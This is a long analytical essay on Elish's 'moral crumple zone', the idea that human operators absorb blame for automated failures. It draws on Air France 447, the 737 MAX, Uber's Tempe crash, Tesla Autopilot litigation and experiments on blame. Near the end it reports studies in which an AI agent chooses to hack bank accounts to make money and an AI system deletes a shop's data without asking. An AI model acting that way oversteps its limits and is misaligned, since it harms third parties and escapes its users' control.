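Regulators certify an autopilot before an airline can use it. Elish explains that they treat it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when something goes wrong. On Flight 447, the autopilot lost its speed readings and disconnected as designed, and the copilot took the controls almost at once, so by that standard the autopilot worked correctly. The certificate covers the equipment but not how a startled person will use it, so a failure in the handoff can only be counted as pilot error.

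Elish cites American guidance for small aircraft, which was not the standard for an A330. It allows pilots three seconds to respond to a malfunction in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and the approach to landing. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure. The time starts only once the pilot has recognised the malfunction, so a designer can pass the test without showing that pilots will recognise it, which is often the hardest part.

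BEA offers better evidence about the airliner itself. The airliner's safety assessment classed the loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure and assumed that pilots would keep control, diagnose the problem quickly and find the right procedure. The investigators concluded that these assumptions had not held. They pointed out that certification also assumes a suitably trained crew without exceptional skills, yet nobody had defined how to check whether the training was suitable. Similarly, the speed sensors exceeded the certification requirements, but those requirements did not represent the conditions that aircraft meet at high altitude.

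Elish concludes that the pilot was the only possible malfunction. That is nearly right within the certification rules, which made the pilots the default explanation. But it overstates what happened afterwards, because the investigators, whose job was not to assign blame, found a better explanation. They recorded faults in the displays, the training and how the industry had learned from earlier incidents.

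### The trials of Air France and Airbus

A French court tried both companies for involuntary manslaughter and acquitted them in April 2023. The judges found that the companies had made mistakes, but that these had not been proven to have caused the crash. The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but then appealed. Throughout the case, both companies denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error.

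On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. According to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* equates the fine to a few minutes of either company's revenue.

The two courts disagreed about causation. Prosecutors had to prove that the companies were negligent and that this negligence led to the deaths. If the copilot's mistakes were an independent cause, they could break the causal link between an unreplaced sensor and the crash. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, rejected that view. She said that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", and that the companies could have avoided the disaster if they had fully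 grasped how serious the sensor failure was. On her reasoning, the companies' negligence had caused the pilots' errors.

Airbus announced that day that it would appeal to France's highest court, and Air France did not immediately say what it would do. Such an appeal would concern points of law and could take years.

A critic of Elish could say that the conviction refutes her. In her account, the pilots absorb the blame and protect the technology, but a court has placed all the criminal responsibility on the manufacturer and the airline, and investigators had published the faults in training and design by 2012. If the blame reached the companies in the end, perhaps the pilots were never a crumple zone and reporters only blamed them first.

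That objection defeats a strong version of her claim, that the makers of an automated system reliably escape blame. It does much less to weaken what she wrote about public perceptions and the immediate aftermath of an accident, because a verdict in 2026 cannot change what people read in 2012. The pilots' families also had to hear two large companies blame the crew for years, and one court accepted that nobody could prove the companies had caused the crash. The case is better evidence that misplaced blame can be corrected with great effort. The correction took 17 years, a deep-sea search for the recorders, an organised group of bereaved families and a written record of earlier sensor failures. An office worker blamed for approving one bad command is unlikely to have any of these.

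The phrase "solely and entirely" makes sense as a finding about which defendants were guilty, since the pilots were dead and not on trial. But readers could mistake it for a full account of the crash, which would have to include the 54 seconds of stall warning. The early headlines were also incomplete because they left out the sensors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The idea can also be tested on two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved a different kind of failure. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Whereas the automation on Flight 447 had handed over control, a program on the MAX called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had never heard of the system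 they were trying to counteract.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it promptly. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A month later the Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong, although they had followed industry guidelines. In 2020 a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond, rather than the assumed four, and had called the result catastrophic.

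People argued about the crews from the start. In April 2019 Ethiopia's transport minister said the Ethiopian pilots had followed the manufacturer's procedures, but later that month Boeing's chief executive said pilots had not completely followed them. The official inquiries found errors by the crews and by Lion Air's maintenance staff. The day before the first crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit. Recovery was therefore possible, but Boeing's safety case depended on ordinary crews recovering reliably.

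Blame moved to the manufacturer much faster than it had after Flight 447. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars to settle a criminal charge in the United States. The second crash came less than five months after the first, which made it hard to believe that the crashes were unrelated cases of poor flying. People could also blame a specific piece of software, as they could with the Therac-25. Flight 447 had no second crash and no such software to blame, which may be why its crew carried the blame for longer.

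### The safety record and the case for one person in charge

None of this justifies taking automation out of the cockpit. In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish wrote that commercial flying had become tremendously safer, "thanks largely to automation". She gives no figures separating automation's effect from that of better engines, weather forecasts or training, but she credits automation despite having good reason to understate its benefits. Accident histories also make pilots and automation together look less safe than they are, because flights on which software prevented a stall don't prompt inquiries.

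Automation makes flying safer, but that does not show that pilots deserve the blame for the crashes that remain. If pilots turned automation off to avoid blame for its failures, more people would probably die, so it would be better to keep the automation and change what manufacturers must prove about the handoff of control to the pilot.

There is also a good argument for giving one pilot final authority. In an emergency, someone must be able to decide without asking permission, and knowing they will have to answer for the decision gives that person a reason to prepare for it. On Flight 447, command was unclear. The captain never formally named his replacement, the two copilots gradually took on each other's roles, and near the end both were moving their control sticks at once. Making clear who was in command might have helped them more than reducing their responsibility.

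But the regulation gives the pilot in command power as well as responsibility. She may depart from the rules, and she can take the controls herself. Flight 447 shows that even these powers are not enough if the displays and training are inadequate. Anyone who wants to hold the restaurant employee as responsible as a captain would first have to explain which of a captain's powers the employee had.

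## The duty to supervise: test drivers and users of driver assistance

Carmakers expect drivers, like pilots, to watch the automation and take over when it fails, though drivers have far less training. In May 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported an idea for using the turn signal to make that responsibility explicit. Tesla was about to release software that could overtake a slower car, but only after the driver had signalled. According to a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Thinks Turn Signals Could Limit The Liability Of Self-Driving Cars*, a driver who hits the signal "theoretically acknowledges" that the road is suitable for passing and so takes responsibility for the manoeuvre. Green Car Reports said this was supposed to remove any doubt about who was responsible for a crash.

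Elish describes the signal as a way for the driver to "sign off" on the lane change, and attributes the proposal to Tesla. But the newspaper's opening lines, which pbokelly (2015) copied onto a blog in *Who’s Responsible when a Driverless Car Crashes?*, cite "people familiar with the technology", not Tesla, so the company may have had other reasons for the design. Durbin (2015), in *Tesla's autopilot lets cars drive, change lanes themselves*, reported that automatic lane changing reached customers on 14 October 2015 as part of a system Tesla called Autopilot.

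The turn signal works much like a confirmation prompt, because the car does not change lanes until a person acts. It is a better prompt than the restaurant employee's box because the driver knows what a lane change is, can check her mirrors, and can wait until the road is clear. If she signals and the car pulls out in front of a lorry she could have seen, it is fair to hold her responsible. But the signal approves only the lane change. She might drive for half an hour without changing lanes, and her last signal does not affect whether the car will stop for a pedestrian.

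The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith made a similar objection within days, in *Tesla and Liability* (2015). He called the headlines about Tesla "solving" liability silly, partly because several parties can be liable for the same crash. He also used the scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE, in which drivers must watch the road constantly at level 2 but may look away at level 3, as long as they take over when the car alerts them to.

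Smith wrote that if Autopilot was a level 2 system, the turn signal alone was "manifestly inadequate", because many drivers would stop paying attention between lane changes. He considered their distraction "entirely foreseeable" and thought some states might hold Tesla liable for encouraging it or failing to design against it. Victims would point to safer designs, such as cars that check for hands on the wheel or track the driver's eyes. Ten years later, a jury in Miami heard much the same argument.

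### The crash in Tempe

Before that, a test driver faced criminal charges for failing to supervise a car. Rafaela Vasquez worked for Uber, which was testing its self-driving cars on public roads. On the night of 18 March 2018 she was in the driver's seat of a Volvo driving itself around a mapped route in Tempe, Arizona. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

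| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Alternated between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary, then moving along the next lane |
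| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions, but discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for people who did.

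When the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the collision's severity, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Vasquez therefore got her first warning a fifth of a second before impact.

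The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British laboratory that recreated the crash with a dummy also found that a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left the Volvo system on.

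In the autumn of 2017, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Before then, the driver had watched the road while a second person recorded unusual events on a laptop. After the change, the driver did both jobs, with a tablet to make recording easier, and Uber could run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Vasquez had begun her training as the second person.

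Her account on a video service streamed a television show throughout the trip. The car's camera showed her looking away from the road, down towards the bottom of the centre console, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The last time was six seconds before impact, and she looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its data showed that she had not. Her lawyers later argued, in a claim never tested at trial, that she had only been listening to the show and was looking at work messages on another phone.

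### Who faced charges

As Elish recounts, Tempe's police chief told a reporter in the days after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault, and that he would not rule out charges against the driver. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability for Uber. The NTSB did not adopt its report, which found that Uber had a poor safety culture, until that November. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

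The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address their inattention only as contributing factors, although more than half of its findings concerned the company. As with Flight 447, the investigators' summary put more weight on the person at the controls than their full report did.

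The investigators also found that Herzberg had crossed illegally and that drugs may have impaired her judgment. But the median had a brick path that looked like a walkway, with signs nearby telling people not to cross. Like Uber, the city had relied on people to follow an instruction that its own design encouraged them to ignore. It replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

### Whether Vasquez deserved the blame

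There is a strong case that she did. Bainbridge's argument about the limits of vigilance applies to people who try to keep watching and can't, but Vasquez hardly tried. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber banned phones, and putting one away takes no special skill. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

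The software's failure did not excuse her either. Uber employed her because it expected the software to fail, and pedestrians who had never agreed to take part in its experiment depended on her. Punishing her may also deter other test drivers. If operators could stream a television show at 44 mph without blame, they would do little to protect the public.

However, the NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The more reliable the machine, the less likely people are to notice its failures. The investigators concluded from decades of research that "humans are very poor at this task". Uber had given the task of monitoring to one person, on a system that delayed braking and gave her no useful warning. It had already switched off a safeguard that did not depend on her attention.

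The company also had good reason to know that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Cameras recorded every driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

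Uber could document the checks that found a violation but not the rest, so we don't know how many recordings it checked to find the 18 cases. It employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, so 18 might be a small minority, but it checked so seldom that they might also be a small part of a widespread habit. Nobody can therefore tell how unusual Vasquez was. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds has a similar weakness, because it comes from the road layout, the lighting and braking tests rather than from observing how other operators reacted after 19 minutes of uneventful driving.

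Vasquez was still at fault, despite the evidence against Uber. She knowingly broke a simple rule, and she could have seen Herzberg by looking up. This makes her a poor example of someone blamed for what she could not control, but she fits another part of Elish's definition because people with as much control escaped the penalty she received. Prosecuting her was defensible given what she did, but Uber faced no criminal penalty for decisions that affected every car in its fleet.

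### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla drivers are not employed to supervise their cars and do not get three weeks of training. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide how far Tesla could rely on drivers to supervise the car.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home from work in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the road as a two-lane county road in Key Largo, Florida, that ended in a T-junction. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light and went through the junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

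On 1 August 2025 the jury found Autopilot defective and awarded 329 million dollars, the legal news service Law360 reported. This included 200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate anyone. The jurors held Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and McGee responsible for the rest, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. Tesla owed about 43 million of the 129 million in compensation and all of the punitive damages, which add up to the 243 million dollars reported in headlines.

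The jurors assigned twice as much fault to the driver as to the manufacturer, but still ordered the manufacturer to pay very large damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to the trade site Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

One dispute on appeal is whether Tesla should have built the car differently. The plaintiffs said it lacked three features: software to block Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that Florida law judges a product by the technology available when it was made. The Chamber argues that these features were neither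 customary nor widely available in 2019, and that the plaintiffs had identified no car that would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for nonexistent hazards and cause other collisions. The same worry had led Uber to delay its brakes.

That reply is fairly strong on braking but weaker on monitoring the driver. Smith had described eye tracking as an available alternative in 2015. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB recommended that six makers of level 2 systems find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and alert them when they were not. Better monitoring could have been practical even if it was rare. It is harder to establish whether it would have saved Benavides Leon, since McGee might have ignored an alert while he searched for his phone. A Tesla expert told the jury that no improved technology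 would have changed McGee's behaviour.

The Chamber also stresses that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had therefore overridden the car's safety features. Electrek describes Autopilot as engaged. Both may be true, because a Tesla driver can press the accelerator without switching off the automatic steering. But his use of the accelerator weakens the claim that he had little control over the car, since he was controlling its speed and could have looked at the road.

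Tesla's main defence was that drivers knew they had to supervise. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, Tesla argued before the trial that McGee alone had caused the collision. The owner's manual and messages on the screen had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. In November 2026 Tesla was still asking the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026). The court had not yet announced a decision.

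The plaintiffs answered that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety. Their September brief, described by Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, said the jury had heard enough evidence to reach that conclusion. Some of that evidence concerned public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, which Bloom let the jury hear despite Tesla's objection. Musk's message could be mixed. In a 2015 remark quoted by Elish, he said the car was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but also that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel.

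The Chamber answers that manufacturers need not warn people about obvious dangers, and that everyone knows distracted driving can kill. The danger of looking away for a few seconds is obvious in an ordinary car, but less obvious in one that steers itself and has a system called Autopilot. The NTSB thought such names could add to public confusion about what the cars can do. A general warning about distraction may not correct a driver's belief that the car will stop for obstacles.

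The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow from the percentages alone. Punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing a minority of the harm. The Chamber argues more directly that Florida law rules out punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product met industry standards. It also objects that the award is almost five times the compensation Tesla owes. The award is only about one and a half times the victims' whole loss, including McGee's share.

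### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

Eight months after the Key Largo crash, another Model S on Autopilot left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and a judge sentenced him to probation in 2023.

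In both crashes, a driver using Autopilot failed to stop at a junction and people died. The Miami jurors could divide the fault between the driver and the manufacturer, but the California court had to decide only whether Aziz Riad was guilty, because criminal courts do not use comparative fault. If Tesla had deserved a third of the blame, a judge might have considered that in sentencing, but it would not have reduced Aziz Riad's guilt by a third.

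Prosecutors can charge companies too, as they did after Flight 447. Charging the driver is usually easier, because the law already requires her to watch the road, and the car's data may show that she didn't. In a case against the manufacturer, prosecutors would have to establish what its staff knew, what they should have done, and whether that would have prevented the deaths. The families of the two people killed near Los Angeles sued both Tesla and Aziz Riad, which put the company's conduct before a civil court.

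### When a duty to supervise is fair

Someone supervising a car that drives itself has to leave their phone alone and stay alert enough to catch the car's mistakes. Almost anyone can do the first, and it is fair to blame people who don't. It is much harder to watch a car drive well for hours and then react within two or three seconds to a hazard it has missed. A company cannot make this possible by requiring it in a contract or a manual. If Vasquez had been looking at the road but had become too inattentive to notice Herzberg in time, the case for prosecuting her would have been much weaker, although Herzberg would still have died.

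The company can often make supervision easier. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, lowered the top speed from 45 to 25 mph, and installed a camera system that alerted the car and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also cut the limit on driving time per shift from ten hours to four. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. These changes suggest that Uber could have protected Herzberg without requiring superhuman attention. Elish reports that Google instead decided it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem and stopped trying to build a car that relied on a person in difficult moments. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise shifts responsibility for the driving away from the person in the seat while an approved system is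 in control.

Tesla's supporters object that holding manufacturers liable for reckless drivers will discourage safety features. The Chamber warns that companies will abandon new technology if adding one innovative feature obliges them to add several more. The risk is real, because cars without driver assistance also crash, and their manufacturers are rarely sued for leaving it out. But American law already expects manufacturers to plan for some careless behaviour. Smith points out that they must generally make cars reasonably safe even for people who do not wear seat belts. A court could require a manufacturer to guard against predictable inattention without making it pay for every crash that a reckless driver causes.

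The way a manufacturer markets a car also affects its defence. If it tells buyers that the car needs constant watching, and checks that they are watching, it has a strong defence when one of them looks away. If it encourages them to trust the car, it has helped to cause the inattention that it later blames on them. This does not excuse a driver who would have reached for his phone in any car, so a court still needs evidence that he relied on what the company said. Law360's *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims* (2026) describes a California class action that challenges the marketing directly, accusing Tesla of unfairly selling its cars as "self-driving". That claim does not require proof that the marketing caused a crash.

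## Do people blame the human more than the machine?

Accidents like those in Tempe and Key Largo differ in too many ways to show how much blame falls on a driver just because she is human. Experimenters can keep the accident the same and change only who was driving. Most use vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before rating how much blame each party deserves, usually from 0 to 100. If Elish is right, participants should blame a person more than a machine when both fail, and still blame her when she could have done little to prevent the harm.

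### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied how people assign blame for crashes in which two drivers shared one car. Their paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, is an early version of one published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. They recruited 786 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about a main driver, who steered, and a standby driver, who had to watch and correct mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver kept the car heading towards a pedestrian, the standby driver did nothing, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined these ratings because the two did not differ significantly.

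| Main driver | Standby driver | Blame for the main driver | Blame for the standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Pairing a machine with a person reduced the machine's blame but added little to the person's. A machine's blame score was 68 or 69 when its partner was another machine, but 53 to 57 when its partner was a person. A human standby driver scored 73 beside a machine and 74 beside another human.

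A second study, with 779 people, added cars that had only one driver. A person driving an ordinary car got a blame score of 76 for failing to swerve, and a person only supervising a self-driving car got 70. This supports Elish more directly, because handing most of the driving to a machine reduced the person's blame by only five or six points.

Participants did not judge machines more leniently in general. In another story, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. A machine that did this scored 84 and a person 87, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also did not think the machine was the less competent driver. In a third study, 973 people read about cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made no significant difference. Machines seem to receive less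 blame mainly when a person has clearly made a mistake too, and Awad and colleagues did not establish why.

They predicted that juries would be biased towards absolving carmakers in such cases, and suggested that national safety rules might have to hold carmakers to account because lawsuits would not. The scores do not support a prediction that strong. Ratings of 53 to 57 are far from absolving carmakers, and the jurors in *Benavides* assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

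### Drivers with little chance to react

Awad's stories presented the driver as deciding not to intervene, which poorly describes someone whose attention has drifted. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 licensed drivers a more realistic story and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed attention checks. In the story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then reaches a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver, Robyn, to take over at once. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

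Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn was either paying full attention, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to take control. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash.

In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points lower than Robyn's and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. Participants understood that a distracted driver would be less able to take over, but they held a distracted Robyn about 10 points *more* responsible than an attentive one. It made no detectable difference whether Robyn had chosen the distraction. Participants also did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer when Robyn was distracted.

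The paper's data do not fully support its title. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants that Robyn could not avoid the crash, but inferred this from earlier research on how badly people take over from automation. They also could not rule out that participants made some allowance for reduced ability. Their estimate is compatible with a drop of up to 0.23 points in responsibility for each point of reduced ability, so participants might have assigned 11 or 12 points less responsibility to a driver they rated 50 points less able.

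The scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately left the meaning of "responsible" open. A participant could give Robyn a high score simply because watching the road was Robyn's job. In many of the written comments, participants reasoned roughly this way, saying that Robyn had chosen to use such a car, knew it needed supervision, and should have expected it to fail. That is a fair argument against someone who reads the news at the wheel. It is weaker against someone whose mind wanders, since people do not choose that, and weaker still against the attentive Robyn, who did what the car required and still received most of the responsibility.

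### How responsible the overseers feel

People in Robyn's position may judge themselves differently. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, put 274 people in charge of a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten short flights. When something went wrong, such as bad weather, the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their moral responsibility on a seven-point scale.

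Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and the effect was large. The reported test statistic implies that the number of actions accounted for about a third of the variation in participants' ranked answers. But people with two, four or six actions did not differ detectably from one another. None of them could have saved the drone on the last flight, so having a choice that looked real seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible for the crash.

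The version with one action closely resembles a confirmation prompt, because the participant could only accept or reject the AI's proposal. Participants rejected it 22 times in about 700 decisions. Rejecting it was not much of an option, since that did nothing to rescue the drone. These participants felt less responsible than those in any other version, but they also made the best decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available on the first nine flights.

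Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices", useless second options that a designer could add to make overseers feel responsible. Their participants were novices and no real drone was at risk, so professional operators might react differently. The researchers also did not ask outsiders to judge the same crashes. Beckers's results suggest that outsiders might judge the overseers more harshly than the overseers judged themselves, but the two studies used different accidents and different questions.

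### When people blame the machine more

Some experiments, however, have found that people blame the machine more. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people read stories about a driver's mistake that caused a crash. The first gave 198 people six stories each, and the second gave 317 people five each. Some participants read only about human drivers and others only about self-driving cars. In both studies, those who read about self-driving cars blamed the car more than the others blamed the human driver for the same mistakes.

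The difference was small. In the larger study, the reported statistics imply that the type of driver accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in blame, once the type of situation is set aside. The situation mattered much more, with average blame at 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was not fully representative and that a larger one would have been more conclusive.

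These results are compatible with Awad's because the two teams made different comparisons. Awad's participants judged a person and a machine in the same car, so the person's mistake could make the machine's seem less important. Each of Franklin's participants judged one driver acting alone. When Awad's team studied cars with one driver, the person and the machine both scored 76 for failing to swerve, so the difference was close to the small one Franklin found. Franklin's design is good for finding out whether people hold machines to a higher standard, but it is poorly suited to testing for a moral crumple zone, which requires a human near the machine.

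Franklin's participants also made a large allowance for difficulty, but Beckers's made no detectable allowance for a driver's reduced ability. Perhaps people more readily excuse a difficulty they can see on the road than one in the driver's head. That would fit both results, though neither study tested it.

AI agents complicate the comparison because they can choose how to reach a goal. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In the first, 50 people read that a user had asked the system to make money and that the system had decided to do it by hacking. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, some participants read that the user had told the system to hack the accounts. They rated the user's blame at 87 and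 the AI's at 47. In both stories, participants put more blame on whoever had chosen hacking as the method.

People can blame an AI more than its user and still judge it less harshly than they would judge a human in its place. In a third experiment, the AI asked a person to make money, and the person decided to hack the accounts. That person scored 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision.

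Participants also blamed the user less when the story described more of the system. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests, blame on the user fell, but judgments of the AI hardly changed. When the story split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28. These comparisons are less reliable than the others because they combine separate experiments. They still support Elish's complaint about accident stories that leave out the designers, since mentioning other contributors appears to reduce the blame on the person at the controls.

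None of these users approved the hacking. An approver falls between the user who asked only for money and the user who ordered the theft, because the AI chose the method and she allowed it. A reasonable guess is that how much people blamed her would depend on whether they thought she had understood the command.

The pattern may also vary by field. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2025 study by Qiao and colleagues in which participants judged humans and AI systems about equally in healthcare. We can't infer from this whether a doctor would be blamed more for following bad AI advice or for rejecting good advice, since the doctor makes the final decision in both cases.

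An AI can even take blame that would otherwise fall on a person. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, studied people who exchanged messages using replies suggested by an AI. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned to the other person. This reverses the roles in Elish's account, although an awkward conversation has much lower stakes than a crash.

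### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

In a lawsuit, somebody has to pay, and it cannot be the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested what mock jurors do with the AI's share of the fault when they learn this. Their 199 American participants first learned a simplified test of fault based on negligence law. Each then judged two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the data deletion that supplied the restaurant example.

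The data-loss story includes details that affect who looks at fault and that the restaurant example lacks. The shop owner had proposed sharing the server and was responsible for managing it, but did not back up or label the files, even though the server company had twice recommended both. The user, who owned the restaurant, did not tell the AI system about the shop's files. Because restaurants must settle delivery complaints within two days, the system treated orders more than a week old as no longer needed and deleted them without asking. The jurors also read that the firm behind the system could easily have made it ask first.

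For each story, the jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the firm that built and ran the AI system, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. They did so most often in the stories about the leaked manuscript and the deleted data, where the AI had helped cause the harm. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first". Jurors who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were at most slightly more likely to assign the AI fault.

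The researchers asked jurors about a case in which an author emailed his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The system later reproduced long passages for other users, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal.

| Division of fault (percent) | Victim | Firm | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the firm takes the AI's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
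| If the other shares grow in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

When the product could no longer be blamed, the juror reduced the firm's share of the fault from 40 to 30 percent. The first measure assumes that the firm should take all 15 of the product's points. By that standard, the juror gave the victim 15 points too many, the user 10 too many and the firm 25 too few. The second measure keeps the relative shares of the other three parties the same by dividing each by 0.85, since they had 85 percent of the fault between them. By that standard, the victim received about 13 points too many, the user about 4 too many and the firm about 17 too few.

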